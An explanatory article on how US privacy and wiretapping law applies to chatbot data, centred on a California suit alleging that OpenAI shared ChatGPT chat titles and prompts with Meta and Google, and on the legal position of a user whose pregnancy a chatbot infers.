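ChatGPT writes the chat titles, so a title can include a sensitive trait that the user never mentioned. For example, if a user asks why coffee suddenly smells revolting and why she is exhausted by eight in the evening, ChatGPT might title the chat "Early pregnancy symptoms". If the complaint is right about how the code works, Meta would then receive ChatGPT's inference without having to make its own. The complaint does not make this argument, but it follows from the mechanism the complaint describes.

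Couture relies on the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act, two sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act and the right to privacy under California's constitution and common law. The 1967 California act originally concerned telephones. It forbids reading "the contents or meaning" of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, or helping someone else do so. Damages can reach $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is more. At $5,000 each, one violation for each of one million Californians would come to $5 billion, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to fight the case or settle early.

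### Whether a chat title counts as contents

The claim under the 1967 act depends partly on whether Meta and Google received the contents of a message or only a record that someone had sent one. Mondaq's *California District Court Draws Critical Line* reports a September 2026 ruling that favours website owners. Two people had sued Universal Music Investments for letting companies such as Meta and Google track them after they had declined cookies. The judge dismissed the wiretapping claim, holding that the pages they visited, the links they clicked and the details of their devices were not contents. A judge could easily treat a chatbot case differently, because neither plaintiff had typed anything into the site. A chat title is much closer to contents because it summarises what the user typed, while a chat's web address looks more like browsing data.

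Cases about health have gone better for users. In August 2025 a jury found that Meta broke the same California act by collecting health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, according to PPC Land. Clough (2026) reports in *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* that in November 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a wiretapping claim to proceed against a laser hair removal chain that had allegedly shared customers' health information with Google. The judge decided only that the customer's account was plausible enough for the case to continue.

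### Whether accepting a privacy policy is consent

OpenAI's main defence is that Couture agreed. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that the company first asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case in July, citing a privacy policy that says users' prompts go to vendors and service providers. Couture rewrote her complaint before the judge ruled. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reports that the new version quotes OpenAI's publicity, including a report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day.

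OpenAI filed a second motion to dismiss in August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that its terms and policy "expressly inform users" that third parties may receive their prompts. OpenAI adds that the policy makes no exception for questions about health or budgeting. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

OpenAI's point about the missing exception helps the company if users can consent by accepting terms that a careful reader could have found, but hurts it if consent has to be specific. A policy that treats a question about a lump the same way as one about the Super Bowl gives users no reason to think about the difference. The phrase "vendors and service providers" also weakens OpenAI's position, because many people would take it to mean companies that help run ChatGPT, not advertising companies that build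 profiles for their own purposes.

A ruling for Couture would still do little to restrict inference. Wiretapping law concerns who reads a message on its way to the recipient. OpenAI is the recipient of everything users type into ChatGPT, so these laws do not stop it from drawing conclusions from the messages and using those conclusions to choose advertisements.

Other cases have ended without a court ruling on any of this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) describes a suit that another Californian, Saje Lim, filed on 5 May with much the same allegations. She withdrew it eight days later, according to p4sc4l's newsletter article *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*. That article carries ChatGPT's byline, so it needs checking against the court record. The plaintiff in a similar case against Perplexity, an AI search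 company, withdrew it on 1 May, and both cases could be refiled.

### Action by regulators

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has brought cases over sensitive inferences from location data. Asking a chatbot about morning sickness can suggest pregnancy, just as visiting a clinic can, but those cases concern people's movements, not their conversations.

State officials have also acted against chatbot companies, for different reasons. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, report that the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. A win for the states would show that general consumer law can apply to a chatbot without a new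 statute, but it would not establish what the company may infer about an adult.

### A pregnancy inferred from questions about food and sleep

Suppose a woman in California asks a chatbot which cheeses are safe to eat, how much coffee is too much and whether it matters if she sleeps on her back. She never says she is pregnant, but the company's model infers it, and she sees an advertisement for prenatal vitamins. Her legal position depends on what the company did between receiving her questions and the advertisement appearing.

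| What the company does | Her position in California |
|---|---|
| Records "probably pregnant" in a profile | Nobody has to ask her. She can demand to see the label and have it corrected. |
| Uses the label to choose advertisements in its own app | She can only opt out, by limiting the use of sensitive information, if the label counts as sensitive and the exception does not apply. |
| Sells the label to a maker of baby food | She can only opt out. |
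| Lets an outside company's code read her messages as she sends them | The company needs her consent. Whether accepting a privacy policy is enough remains undecided. |
| Matches the advertisement to her current question and keeps no label | Probably nothing applies. |

The last row most closely matches the description of ChatGPT's generic advertisements, although OpenAI's rules are meant to keep advertisements away from conversations about personal health. The company could sell her the vitamins without holding an inference that she could inspect. In the first row, she has a right to inspect the inference, but companies have between 45 and 90 days to answer a request, and 90 days is about a third of a pregnancy.

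She also has to suspect that the label exists. If she was never pregnant, she can correct it by telling the company so. If she has since miscarried, she would have to tell an advertising system about her loss to stop it from showing her ads for prams. Bonta and Lee cite pregnancy as a sensitive inference that can be especially painful when it is incorrect or out of date.

Her rights could be different in another state. Washington's act could cover the label as health information derived from other data, Colorado's rules could treat it as a sensitive data inference, and Maryland's limits could apply if the label counts as sensitive data. In a state with no general privacy law, she would have no comparable right to see the label, correct it or refuse its sale. She would also find it harder to challenge third-party tracking code there, because federal wiretap law generally allows interception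 if one party to the communication consents, and that party can be the company that put the code on its own website.
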